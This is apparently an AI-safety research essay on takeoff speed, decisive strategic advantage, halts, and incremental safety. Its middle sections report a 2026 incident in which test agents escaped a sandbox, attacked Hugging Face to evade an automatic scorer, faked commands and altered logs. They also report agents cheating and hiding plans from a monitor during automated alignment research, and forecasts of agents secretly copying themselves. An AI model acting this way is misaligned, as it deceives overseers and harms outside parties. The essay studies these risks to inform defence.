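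Sixteen months of progress is a little over half the progress made between the first ChatGPT and o3. The leader would have clearly better AI, but it is hard to see how it could stop every other developer with that alone. But if returns to software research are higher, with $r$ starting at 2.4 instead of 1.2, a three-month lead peaks at about nine years of progress and a seven-week lead at about eight, because the leader gets through most of the explosion before the rival's has properly begun. These figures are an extreme case, since software in that run doubles every five hours at its fastest, which is hard to reconcile with the months it takes to train a new model. Still, whether an ordinary lead becomes a huge one seems to depend more on the strength of the feedback loop than on the length of the lead.

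### Why leads shrink when everyone speeds up

The calculation above holds the lead in time constant while progress accelerates. Daniel Kokotajlo once made a similar assumption and later withdrew it.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a single AI project could still come to dominate if, as Christiano forecast, AI is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people had taken that forecast to mean that no single project could. Kokotajlo argued that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. By 1860, for instance, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be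 enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, and technology projects often have leads of that length. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The leader would also have to keep its lead, and Kokotajlo thought it could do so by hoarding its discoveries. Britain tried this during the Industrial Revolution and failed, but it had to guard an entire economy for decades. An AI company is smaller and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. Even if research became 10 to 100 times faster, spies and disgruntled employees wouldn't speed up to match. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

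Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage) says the original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose an industry makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader has 100 that nobody else knows, which puts it a year ahead. If the industry speeds up to 1,000 discoveries a year, the same 100 secrets give it a lead of only about five weeks, and it would need 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

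Whether the leader can build up that many secrets depends on where its progress comes from. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, they are like two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of what speeds up the leader also speeds up its rivals. The leader's advantage in ideas then grows only slightly, while its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Multiplying that shorter lead by the faster speed of progress gives roughly the advantage the leader started with, which nobody would call decisive today.

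One reader asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas anyway. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". Nobody has a good estimate of how large the lead must be on either measure. Another reader suggested half of the world's economic output as an upper bound, since an AI that controlled more than that could probably win by ordinary military force. The conquistadors took over empires with fairly small technological advantages, so the true threshold could be far lower.

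Time leads should probably shrink in the first stage of a takeoff, while people still do much of the research, because companies learn from one another's papers and products and hire one another's staff. In the second stage, a company's own AI does nearly all of its research, so most new ideas come from inside and don't have to reach a human who could take them elsewhere. This stage is probably much closer to the case of the two cars without wind. In his review, Kokotajlo makes a related exception for an unevenly spread takeoff. If one company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thinks that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

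Christiano objected that a project that hoards its innovations must still trade for chips, energy and other companies' technology. Projects that sell something valuable can buy more of these and overtake one that relies on investors' money. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project. A company can also sell what its AI does without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The risk of theft is harder to dismiss, because anyone who copies a finished model benefits from all the secret ideas behind it and needs only enough chips to run it.

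Christiano and Kokotajlo turned out to disagree less than either had thought. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted only that a company could do the same.

### Software can get ahead of factories

A weakness of using Kokotajlo's examples from military history here is that a country 30 years ahead had also already built 30 years' worth of better ships and aircraft. A company that has gone through a software explosion in a few months has far better AI, but the chips, power stations and machinery around it are much the same as before.

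How long it takes to turn better AI into physical power is a central concern of Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They distinguish explosions by what AI has to improve for progress to become very fast:

| Explosion | What AI improves | Slowest step | Who gains power | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and data | Training a new model, about 3 months | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States | About 50% |
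| AI-technology | Also chip designs | Producing the new chips, many months | Also the chip industry in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Also the production of chips, using robots | Building factories, years | A broad industrial base, including China and the Gulf states | About 90% |

The probabilities are very rough and ignore obstacles such as regulation and war. At the recent rate of growth, the industry would need about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist. AI might shorten all these delays, but at first it would be subject to them.

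Power becomes most concentrated in a software explosion. If the explosion is large enough, a single country or even a single company could get very far ahead, and Davidson and colleagues warn that its leaders might use the AI to stage a coup. If software alone isn't enough, progress depends on suppliers in several countries, who can demand a share of the benefits or refuse to deliver. Davidson and colleagues also find it plausible that a fast software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude and the later, physical explosions start slowly. In that scenario, the leader has a large advantage for some months, then has to wait for factories while others catch up, much as in Forethought's median run.

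A developer that wants to act during those months needs methods that require little new manufacturing, most obviously hacking and persuasion. In his review, Kokotajlo likewise imagines a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism with advanced technology, "and maybe some skullduggery", rather than through war. He usually assumes that AI has already taken over the company. Such methods suit a coup or a hostile AI much better than a careful developer who only wants to stop others from building dangerous systems, so the possibility of a decisive advantage is more useful as a warning than as a safety plan.

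Yudkowsky tries to get around the same limit with his example of nanomachines, since an AI that could design self-copying machines wouldn't have to wait for factories. If such machines are possible, the delays in the table offer little protection. But designing them would require an AI much further ahead of its rivals than a lead of a few months normally puts it.

### Why a few years may not be enough

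A short lead over other developers makes a decisive act harder, but it also makes the problem the act is meant to solve more urgent. If open models stay a few months behind the best closed ones, then a few months after the leader builds a dangerous AI, anyone with enough chips will be able to run one just as dangerous. Gradual safety work must then keep up with many developers at once.

*The Problem*, an August 2025 essay from Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI is unlikely to stay near human level for long. In Go, AI took about a year to go from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. After such a jump, developers would have to direct a superintelligence with methods that shape an AI's behaviour but don't reliably control its goals. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of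 human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

If AI does spend a few years near human level, the case depends on how much safety research people can do in that time. Some research is serial, meaning each step depends on the one before, so adding researchers doesn't speed it up much. Suppose the missing theory of alignment would take people 20 years of such work. AI that thinks 30 times as fast, as in Forethought's scenario, could do it in eight months. But if people had to do a quarter of it themselves, because they couldn't trust the AI with that part or couldn't check its answers, the work would take five and a half years. That is too long for a three-year takeoff but would fit into a ten-year pause. The 20 years and the quarter are only illustrations, and no one has good estimates of either.

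MIRI also shares Yudkowsky's view that many alignment problems won't show up in tests on weaker systems. When an early AI plots to deceive its developers, it tends to do so badly, so some observers conclude that this behaviour is harmless. Training an AI not to have dangerous thoughts may only teach it to hide them.

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky explained how a sudden change in behaviour could follow from a smooth change in ability. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators won't try anything, because they would catch it, but one that can hide everything will act. The two might be only hours apart in development, so years of observing the weaker one would show good behaviour and give no warning. The argument assumes that operators learn only what the AI reveals during normal use. Researchers can also set up situations in which an AI wrongly believes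 that nobody is watching, and a longer takeoff gives them more chances to do so. How well this works depends on whether the AI can recognise the tests.

Later developers remain a problem because even if one company sees the danger and stops to work on alignment, Yudkowsky expects another to go ahead. He doesn't expect weaker AI to help much in the meantime, because the obstacles to using it are often institutional. He noted that designing a vaccine already took only about a day, and that bureaucracy took up nearly all the remaining time. A year of excellent advice from safe AI would achieve little if governments and companies took three years to act on it.

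The comments under *The Problem* include two secondhand accounts of how much Yudkowsky thinks a ten-year pause would help. Buck Shlegeris wrote that Yudkowsky expects humanity to fail even if researchers could spend those ten years using human-level AI to work on aligning superintelligence. Shlegeris himself disagrees. The commenter he was answering thought he had overstated Yudkowsky's view, and that Yudkowsky would still bet on failure but give humanity noticeably better odds. Failure would remain likely because researchers might not do the work needed to keep human-level AI under control for that long, and because AI companies weren't attempting the "technical philosophy" that alignment requires.

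The same commenter gave a 60% chance that success requires difficult philosophical work that needs a lot of serial time and that AI can only partly take over. He thought it would be crazy to put the chance below 15%, and that even 15% made an indefinite pause "basically necessary", or at least made it a clear mistake for humanity not to pause. Someone replied that these two claims differ, because a pause is necessary only if there is no chance of success without it. If there is a 15% chance that a lot of serial time is needed, a person deciding what to work on may do more good by preparing for the other 85%.

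Another participant thought that spending 1,000 years on alignment research, while raising capabilities very carefully, would be a natural choice given what is at stake. On that view, three years and ten years are both emergencies. The reply was that even someone who prefers 1,000 years might aim for ten, because a ten-year pause is much easier to achieve.

According to an estimate in another comment in the discussion, three years of work with near-human AI would cut the chance of an AI takeover to about a third. That would lower MIRI's figure of 90% to about 30%. A few years could therefore make a large difference and still leave a risk that almost no one would accept for any other technology. Much of the disagreement about whether a decisive strategy is needed is about how to respond to a risk of that size. People who want to lower it further through ordinary work and people who want to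 stop development altogether may have similar estimates of the danger.

### From a single act to an enforced halt

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky still assigned the decisive act to the developers of the first AGI. By 2025, MIRI was asking governments to halt development.

The arguments for a pivotal act and for a halt share largely the same premises, but a pivotal act requires at least one very capable AI that does what its builders want. MIRI thinks the odds of aligning a superintelligence built within the next decade are extraordinarily low, so by its estimate nobody would probably have an AI they could safely use for such an act. A halt doesn't require one, because people and governments can carry it out with the powers they already have.

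Kokotajlo's 2019 argument includes an option halfway between the two. A project that had aligned its AI might use its technical advantage to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects, instead of taking over the world. Someone would still have to build and align an AGI before the ban took effect.

The physical delays that make it harder for a company to carry out a decisive act also make it easier to halt AI development. Advanced chips come from a supply chain that runs through a handful of countries, and a new factory takes years to build. A coalition of those countries could restrict the supply without being ahead in AI. A takeoff of a few years, unlike one of days, also leaves some time to negotiate after the first clear warnings.

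Controlling chips wouldn't be enough to make a halt last. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. If that continued for ten years, developers could train the same AI with roughly 1/59,000 of the computing power, and a limit that once covered only huge data centres would have to cover far smaller ones. Research would probably slow down if nobody could run large experiments, but the limit would still have to fall every year, or the halt would also have to cover research on algorithms, even though publishing an idea is much harder to detect than building a data centre.

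Whether governments would agree in time is at least as uncertain. In 2021, Yudkowsky himself criticised the idea that a visible crisis would make the world adopt the policies AI safety researchers favour. He observed that during the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed, and politicians never discussed many measures he considered obvious. A halt would need a stronger response than the pandemic got, and rival countries would have to agree to stop developing a technology that makes a great deal of money. Some people who share much of MIRI's concern therefore propose agreements that are meant to be temporary. *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, proposes one that Lawfare describes as relying on extreme transparency between the United States and China.

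### The trouble with planning to act alone

The possibility of a decisive act could affect other people's behaviour long before anyone can perform it. AI risk researcher Andrew Critch argued in a 2022 essay that the intention to perform a pivotal act does harm in itself. A developer that plans to shut down all the others gives them a reason to distrust it and to race ahead to avoid being shut down.

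This objection is stronger if takeoff is slower. If takeoff lasted a week, rivals would hardly have time to react to such a plan. Over several years, they would have many chances to find out about it, either from employees who leave or because the developer has stopped publishing its work. They could then try to steal its models or persuade their governments to intervene. These reactions might shrink the developer's lead, and racing would leave other developers less time for safety.

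A defender of pivotal acts can fairly answer that companies and countries are already racing, and that one developer's restraint wouldn't stop them. But companies that compete for customers can still share safety research or agree on standards, and they are less likely to trust a competitor enough to do so if it plans to put them out of business by force. A plan to help an international body enforce a ban would be less provocative, because the other developers' governments would have a say in it.

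Christiano thinks a single decisive act is unnecessary and dangerous to plan for. He has argued that aligned AI could help with alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and take up the opportunities an unaligned AI would need to grow quickly, such as poorly secured computers and easy ways of making money. A dangerous AI that appeared later would then have less to exploit and would face many capable systems working against it. None of this has to happen at one moment or under one developer's control.

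Yudkowsky replies that AI weak enough to be safe won't change the world enough to protect it. How convincing this is depends on the institutions around the AI. A computer's owner can fix vulnerable software quickly if they want to, but building vaccine factories takes permits, money and years of work. A three-year takeoff may be long enough to fix the software but too short to build the factories. And if most of the progress comes in the last few months, defenders will have little time to use their best tools before equally capable AI is available to an attacker.

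Even a developer that rejected all these objections would have to trust its AI. If, as Yudkowsky claims, no weak pivotal act exists, the developer would have to rely on a dangerous system before seeing it do anything comparable. Each month of checking would shorten the developer's lead by a month. Training a new model takes about three months, so a developer that was seven weeks ahead and found a serious flaw couldn't train a replacement before its rival caught up. With a seven-month lead, it could train two in succession if it spent almost no time finding out what had gone wrong.

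## What can gradual strengthening achieve in a few years?

An incremental strategy needs many repairs and defences, each of which has to arrive before the danger it addresses. It doesn't need a developer with a lead large enough to stop all the others. Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky relied on three mechanisms: developers learn from failures in weaker AI, aligned AI does much of the alignment research, and society becomes harder to attack. All of this has to happen within a takeoff of perhaps one to five years, and much of the gain in capability may come in the last few months.

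Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gives the fullest statement of this view in *Success without dignity* (2023), and credits much of it to conversations with Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman. He argues that people first have to build AI of roughly human level that is both powerful and safe. They then have to keep others from releasing dangerous AI, which remains possible even though a safe way to build AI exists. He gives humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. He thinks AI of roughly human level might be extremely hard to align, but it might also be easy, in which case safe systems would greatly outnumber dangerous ones and could help people keep it that way.

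### A world with many intermediate AIs

Scott Alexander talked to Kokotajlo and others involved with Davidson's report about what such a takeoff would look like. His Astral Codex Ten post *Tales of takeover in CCF world* (CCF is Davidson's compute-centric framework) describes a world where millions of people get an AI assistant as clever as the cleverest humans within months of its invention. Companies hand it their cognitive work, then build automated laboratories and factories to use its ideas. Perhaps three to ten companies train the underlying models. No model is far ahead of the rest, so an early AI with the wrong goals would be unlikely to take over alone.

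A takeoff lasting a few years gives people chances to learn that a one-week takeoff would not. In one of Alexander's stories, a company or government offers an amnesty, promising a reward to any AI that admits it is misaligned. Researchers could then question the AI, work out where its training went wrong and recall every other copy of the model. The offer would be pointless if the AI could seize what it wanted, but a closely watched early system might be better off accepting a modest reward. Kokotajlo mainly worries that people would break the promise and that the AI would expect them to. Someone would have to make the promise credible before the first AI had a reason to accept it.

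Noticing a problem is also easier than acting on it. Alexander compares humanity to the native peoples who knew that Europeans threatened their independence but still invited them into local wars because the losing side needed an ally. For the same reason, the United States and China could each use AI that might be misaligned. People probably wouldn't agree on which systems were misaligned either. Kokotajlo gives only about a 5% chance that humans would keep a tolerable place if misaligned AIs already ran most of the economy, so early warnings are useful only if they lead to better alignment. Alexander expects all of this to happen within three or four years.

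### What the Hugging Face attack revealed, and how quickly

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of roughly 900 tasks in which an AI has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI (2026) reports that it had switched off the filters that normally block such work, and that the test machines could reach the outside world only through a program that fetches software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet.

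*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives most of the dates below. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) is the source for the earliest warnings and the break-in at OpenAI itself.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
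| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the message board, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 8–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, most intensely from 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, and another alert goes off |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible and says so publicly |
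| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. After the first sign, OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that its agents had attacked another company. OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI itself three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

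The first public explanation was also wrong, or at least badly incomplete. In July OpenAI said the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already use a trick to produce an answer to any task, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to keep the automatic scorer from detecting it. The difference matters because a company that believes its AI steals answers will secure the answers, which would not have prevented this attack.

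The investigations found causes that developers can work on. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and some were rewarded for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and got full credit. Very hard tasks made the problem worse. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the hardest 22%, some of which may have no solution. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing, so the problem was not limited to one company.

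This is roughly how the first mechanism is supposed to work. AI too weak to cause a catastrophe did something alarming, outsiders studied it, and developers learned about a flaw in how they train their models. A sound public explanation came three months after the first sign. Training a new model without the flaw might take another three. If each round of learning takes six months, a one-year takeoff allows two rounds, a three-year takeoff six, and a five-year takeoff ten. In Forethought's median run, three years of progress happen in seven months, which leaves time for one round.

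That arithmetic is crude, since developers can work on several flaws at once and can fix some without training a new model. But it probably makes the last stage look better than it would be. In the median run, AI makes slightly more than a year's worth of progress in three months, so an explanation that took three months to produce would describe a model developers had already replaced.

OpenAI could have responded much faster with the evidence it had, and it says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Better monitoring would shorten the first part of each round, and OpenAI has since increased its scrutiny of what agents do and how they reason. The second part depends partly on access. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases,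 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts from a single week. Companies could agree to such access before the next incident, while they have no attack to contain and lawyers aren't advising them to stay silent.

### AI that behaves well until it is strong enough not to

Learning from weaker systems works only if they show the faults that matter, but Yudkowsky expects an AI to behave well as long as it can't get away with behaving badly.

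AI can apparently acquire the motive to cheat its overseers well before it has the patience or skill to hide, which gives developers something to study. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents went ahead even though they could not get away with it. This counts against the simplest version of the view that AI will misbehave only when it can get away with it.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) gives Cotra's personal view of the METR and Redwood investigation, in which she took part. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while it ran another. The investigators discovered the attempts to manipulate logs on their second-to-last day. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to fool people, but they were altering the same records that people read. Cotra thinks they could easily have tried to fool human investigators instead.

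She therefore doubts that another warning this clear will come before it is too late. She expects that within six months the most capable agents will be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. Such copies could weaken the company's monitoring and get newer models to cooperate with them, while staff handed more and more of their work to the same systems. She bases the six-month forecast on judgement rather than a model, but if it is right, there is time for one round of the learning just described.

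A count of incidents leaves out any that stay hidden. If a company fixes its training and the number of incidents falls by 90%, the AI may be cheating less or cheating more discreetly, and the count is the same either way. To tell which, researchers need evidence beyond the AI's ordinary behaviour. They can create false opportunities to misbehave that the AI can't distinguish from real ones, or look for deceptive reasoning inside the model. Karnofsky thinks even one hard-won discovery of such reasoning would help a great deal. His example is a model that seems to have become perfectly well behaved, until researchers see that it checks each situation for a safe chance to misbehave.

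Incremental safety methods have to be ready while AI misbehaviour is still easy to catch. When mid-2026 models plan to cheat, the plan still tends to appear in their written reasoning, where a monitor can read it. A takeoff of three to five years gives researchers some time to develop methods that don't depend on readable reasoning, and to test them on models whose misbehaviour they can still confirm by reading it. In a one-year takeoff, they would mostly have to use the methods that exist when it begins.

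### Alignment research by AI

The second mechanism would make better use of a short takeoff. If AI does the alignment research, it could do years of work in a few months.

By August 2026 there was an experiment on this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of a model. They chose ten kinds of failure:

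- telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy)
- giving in to disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks)
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on one chip, and posted the score for the other copies to see and build on. A separate monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data.

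The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. On each, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero. For each failure, one benchmark was kept secret from the agents to test whether the improvement carried over.

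AI agents closed part of the gap for all ten failures, from 26% to 96% depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the study. Their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human proposal both passed the check on general capabilities and scored above zero. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared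 with $150 for the researchers.

The agents' lead over the humans is smaller than it looks. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents could try again about 150 times, and the best of 150 noisy scores will be partly due to luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human researchers closed 20%. But Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, AI searches for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

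The check on capabilities was also rather weak, because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The chosen methods passed even though they made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. A company that had to sell the resulting model might not accept those drops.

A smaller experiment came closer to what an AI company would need during a takeoff. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap. The version Anthropic released after full training closed 72%. So a weaker AI can help correct a stronger one, at least when the difference in capability is small. These two models were two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than half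 of what one doubling of effective compute has usually added.

### Keeping pace with capabilities

AI that speeds up alignment research doesn't make anyone safer if it speeds up capabilities research even more. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which covers an earlier experiment from April, raised the question of whether AI can help alignment researchers as much as it already helps develop new models.

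A simple calculation shows what this would take. Let $h$ be the share of safety work that only people can do or check, measured by the time it takes now. Even if AI does everything else instantly, safety work speeds up by a factor of at most $1/h$. To keep up with AI that progresses $c$ times as fast as before, it therefore needs

$$h \le \frac{1}{c}$$

If AI doubles the pace of progress, as it might during the years of partial automation, people can still be needed for half of the safety work. In Forethought's median run, three years of progress take seven months, which is about five times the recent pace, so people can be needed for at most a fifth. In the run with higher returns to research, where ten years of progress take half a year, the limit is a twentieth. The calculation assumes that safety work is keeping up today and that the amount needed grows in step with capability, both of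 which may be too generous. (It also ignores the possibility, central to the case for a long halt, that some of the work has to happen in sequence.)

The size of $h$ depends mostly on how much of the work has results that a machine can check. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures because a benchmark could show whether a method worked. Nobody has such a benchmark for finding out what a model really believes, or for supervising an AI on problems its supervisors can't solve. On that kind of work, an AI doing the research can be mistaken or dishonest and still produce a wrong answer that human reviewers accept, and more AI labour then produces more such answers.

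Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. Others may show up only when an agent works on something for days. In the study, each agent tried about 30 methods in two days. If each trial had needed a five-day run to check whether the fault was gone, the same 30 trials would have taken five months. More chips would allow more trials side by side, but each agent improved on the results of earlier trials, and more chips wouldn't shorten a five-day run. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

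A later review also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, or 2.4%. In most cases an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the reported results came from cheating. The 2.4% is a lower bound because the reviewer, like the agents, was Claude Opus 4.8 and could count only the cheating it recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the attempts, since Claude still tends to reveal them in its reasoning, but says future models may not.

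Karnofsky has a good reply to the worry about pace, which is that safety research doesn't have to keep up forever. It would be enough to find one alignment method that needs few resources and keeps working as AI grows stronger, or to demonstrate the danger convincingly enough to make governments act. A few months between human-level AI and far stronger AI could then be enough, if millions of AI researchers work through them. This is probably the best hope for the second stage of a takeoff. But it relies on one large success instead of gradual improvement, so it is more like a decisive strategy than the incremental label suggests.

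### Why defences that everyone must adopt take longer

The third mechanism is to leave a dangerous AI with less to exploit, by fixing vulnerable software, watching for attacks and passing laws that make developers careful. This depends less on how fast research moves than on how fast other people act on it.

Davidson's estimate of three years from partial to full automation refers to AI's capabilities. He expects people to take about ten years to put those capabilities to use across the economy. Even the shorter figure depends on organisations making it a priority to adapt to AI, and most don't prioritise security until they have had a security incident.

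Slow adoption also has an advantage, because companies that take ten years to hand over their work to AI don't hand over much control in the first three. But it hurts defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one capable system and one weak target, while a defence such as safer software protects only those who have installed it. If dangerous capability arrives in year three and the typical organisation adopts good defences in year eight, that organisation is exposed for five years.

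Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how fast a well-prepared organisation can respond to an attack. AI sorted through the company's security signals and flagged the attack. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally have taken days. The company fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its stolen credentials.

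Even so, Hugging Face ran into a problem that nobody had planned for. The leading commercial models' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own computers. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme for trusted security users after the attack. Doing so beforehand would have taken very little effort, and other companies that hold important data or run important systems could be given the same access now.

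Laws and changes to shared infrastructure take longer. The table compares the two responses to the attack with three cases whose dates are known: California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents; the European Union's AI Act; and the American programme for encryption that future quantum computers can't break. The encryption programme resembles AI safety in that engineers have to replace something everywhere before the danger exists.

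| Measure | Start | End | Time | Fits in 1 year? | In 3? | In 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face ends the attack | Detection, July 2026 | Attack over, July 2026 | 2 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investigators explain the attack | First sign, May 2026 | Public reports, August 2026 | 3 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 months | Barely | Yes | Yes |
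| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties apply, August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act: power to enforce those duties | Proposal, April 2021 | Powers begin, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | No | No | No |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | Call for designs, December 2016 | First final standards, August 2024 | 7 years 8 months | No | No | No |

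The last row covers only the standards. Banks, governments and software companies then have to replace the old encryption, which will take many more years. Some of the time spent on the standards was useful. In 2022 researchers broke one of the later candidate designs in about an hour on an ordinary computer, and a faster programme might have put it into use before then.

California's figure may make legislation look easier than it is, because much of the argument had already taken place over a stricter bill that failed the year before. The European figure may be too pessimistic, because lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, so that part took less than the full five years. A government that started from nothing when AI could do a fifth of cognitive work might pass a law like California's within a three-year takeoff. It would probably not get a law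 like Europe's into force in that time, and it certainly couldn't replace a basic layer of the world's software at the old pace.

Even once a law is in force, it may not cover the most dangerous models. The AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but only after a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because an unreleased OpenAI research model carried out most of it. During a software explosion, the most dangerous models would be the ones that companies use internally and haven't released. Amending the Act to cover them would take more time.

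Much of this time can be spent before the takeoff. Legislators can pass laws now that grant powers once AI reaches a certain capability, and software companies can fix old flaws before AI can exploit them. AI may also speed up the technical work, since it can find and repair flaws in programs that nobody has looked at for years. It can't do much to shorten the time legislators need to agree, or to help a hospital that can't turn off its computers for an upgrade.

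### Whether partial measures add up

To deal with the lead times, Karnofsky proposes beginning with measures that a few organisations can take by themselves. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), he says he has no plan for avoiding catastrophe and prefers a playbook. It contains four measures, each of which would help a little if it went moderately well and a lot if it went very well, even if people neglected the others.

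| Measure | What a small success would bring | What a large success would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | More accurate feedback in training, or one convincing demonstration of deception | A cheap method that still works on AI far beyond human level |
| Standards and monitoring | A flawed voluntary standard that makes careless scaling embarrassing and expensive | Governments adopt the standard and enforce it internationally |
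| A successful, careful AI company | Good practices that others copy, and money for safety research | A lead of several months to spend on automated safety research |
| Information security | Stealing a powerful model becomes slow and unreliable | Perhaps an environment that can contain a misaligned AI |

Karnofsky sees voluntary standards as a way around slow legislation. If several companies follow a standard, they create a supply of auditors, tests and experienced people. A government that decides to regulate tends to hire those people and copy their methods instead of starting from nothing. Critics object that companies will find loopholes in any such standard. Karnofsky largely agrees but thinks that a standard with loopholes still changes what companies do. In *Success without dignity*, he compares it to a mosquito net: one can say that the net has gaping holes without concluding that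 whoever sleeps under it will get malaria.

He is more hesitant about the careful company, because an AI company can do almost unlimited harm and there is always an argument for moving fast now to be influential later. He also discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic, which sees itself as that kind of company. His best case needs a lead of several months, but the models at the top of Epoch AI's index have stayed there for a median of seven weeks.

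Karnofsky and the supporters of a decisive strategy disagree most clearly about what a small improvement is worth. He thinks that humanity is not "stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve". On a logistic curve, the probability of success $p$ rises with the quality of preparation $x$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dx} = p(1-p)$$

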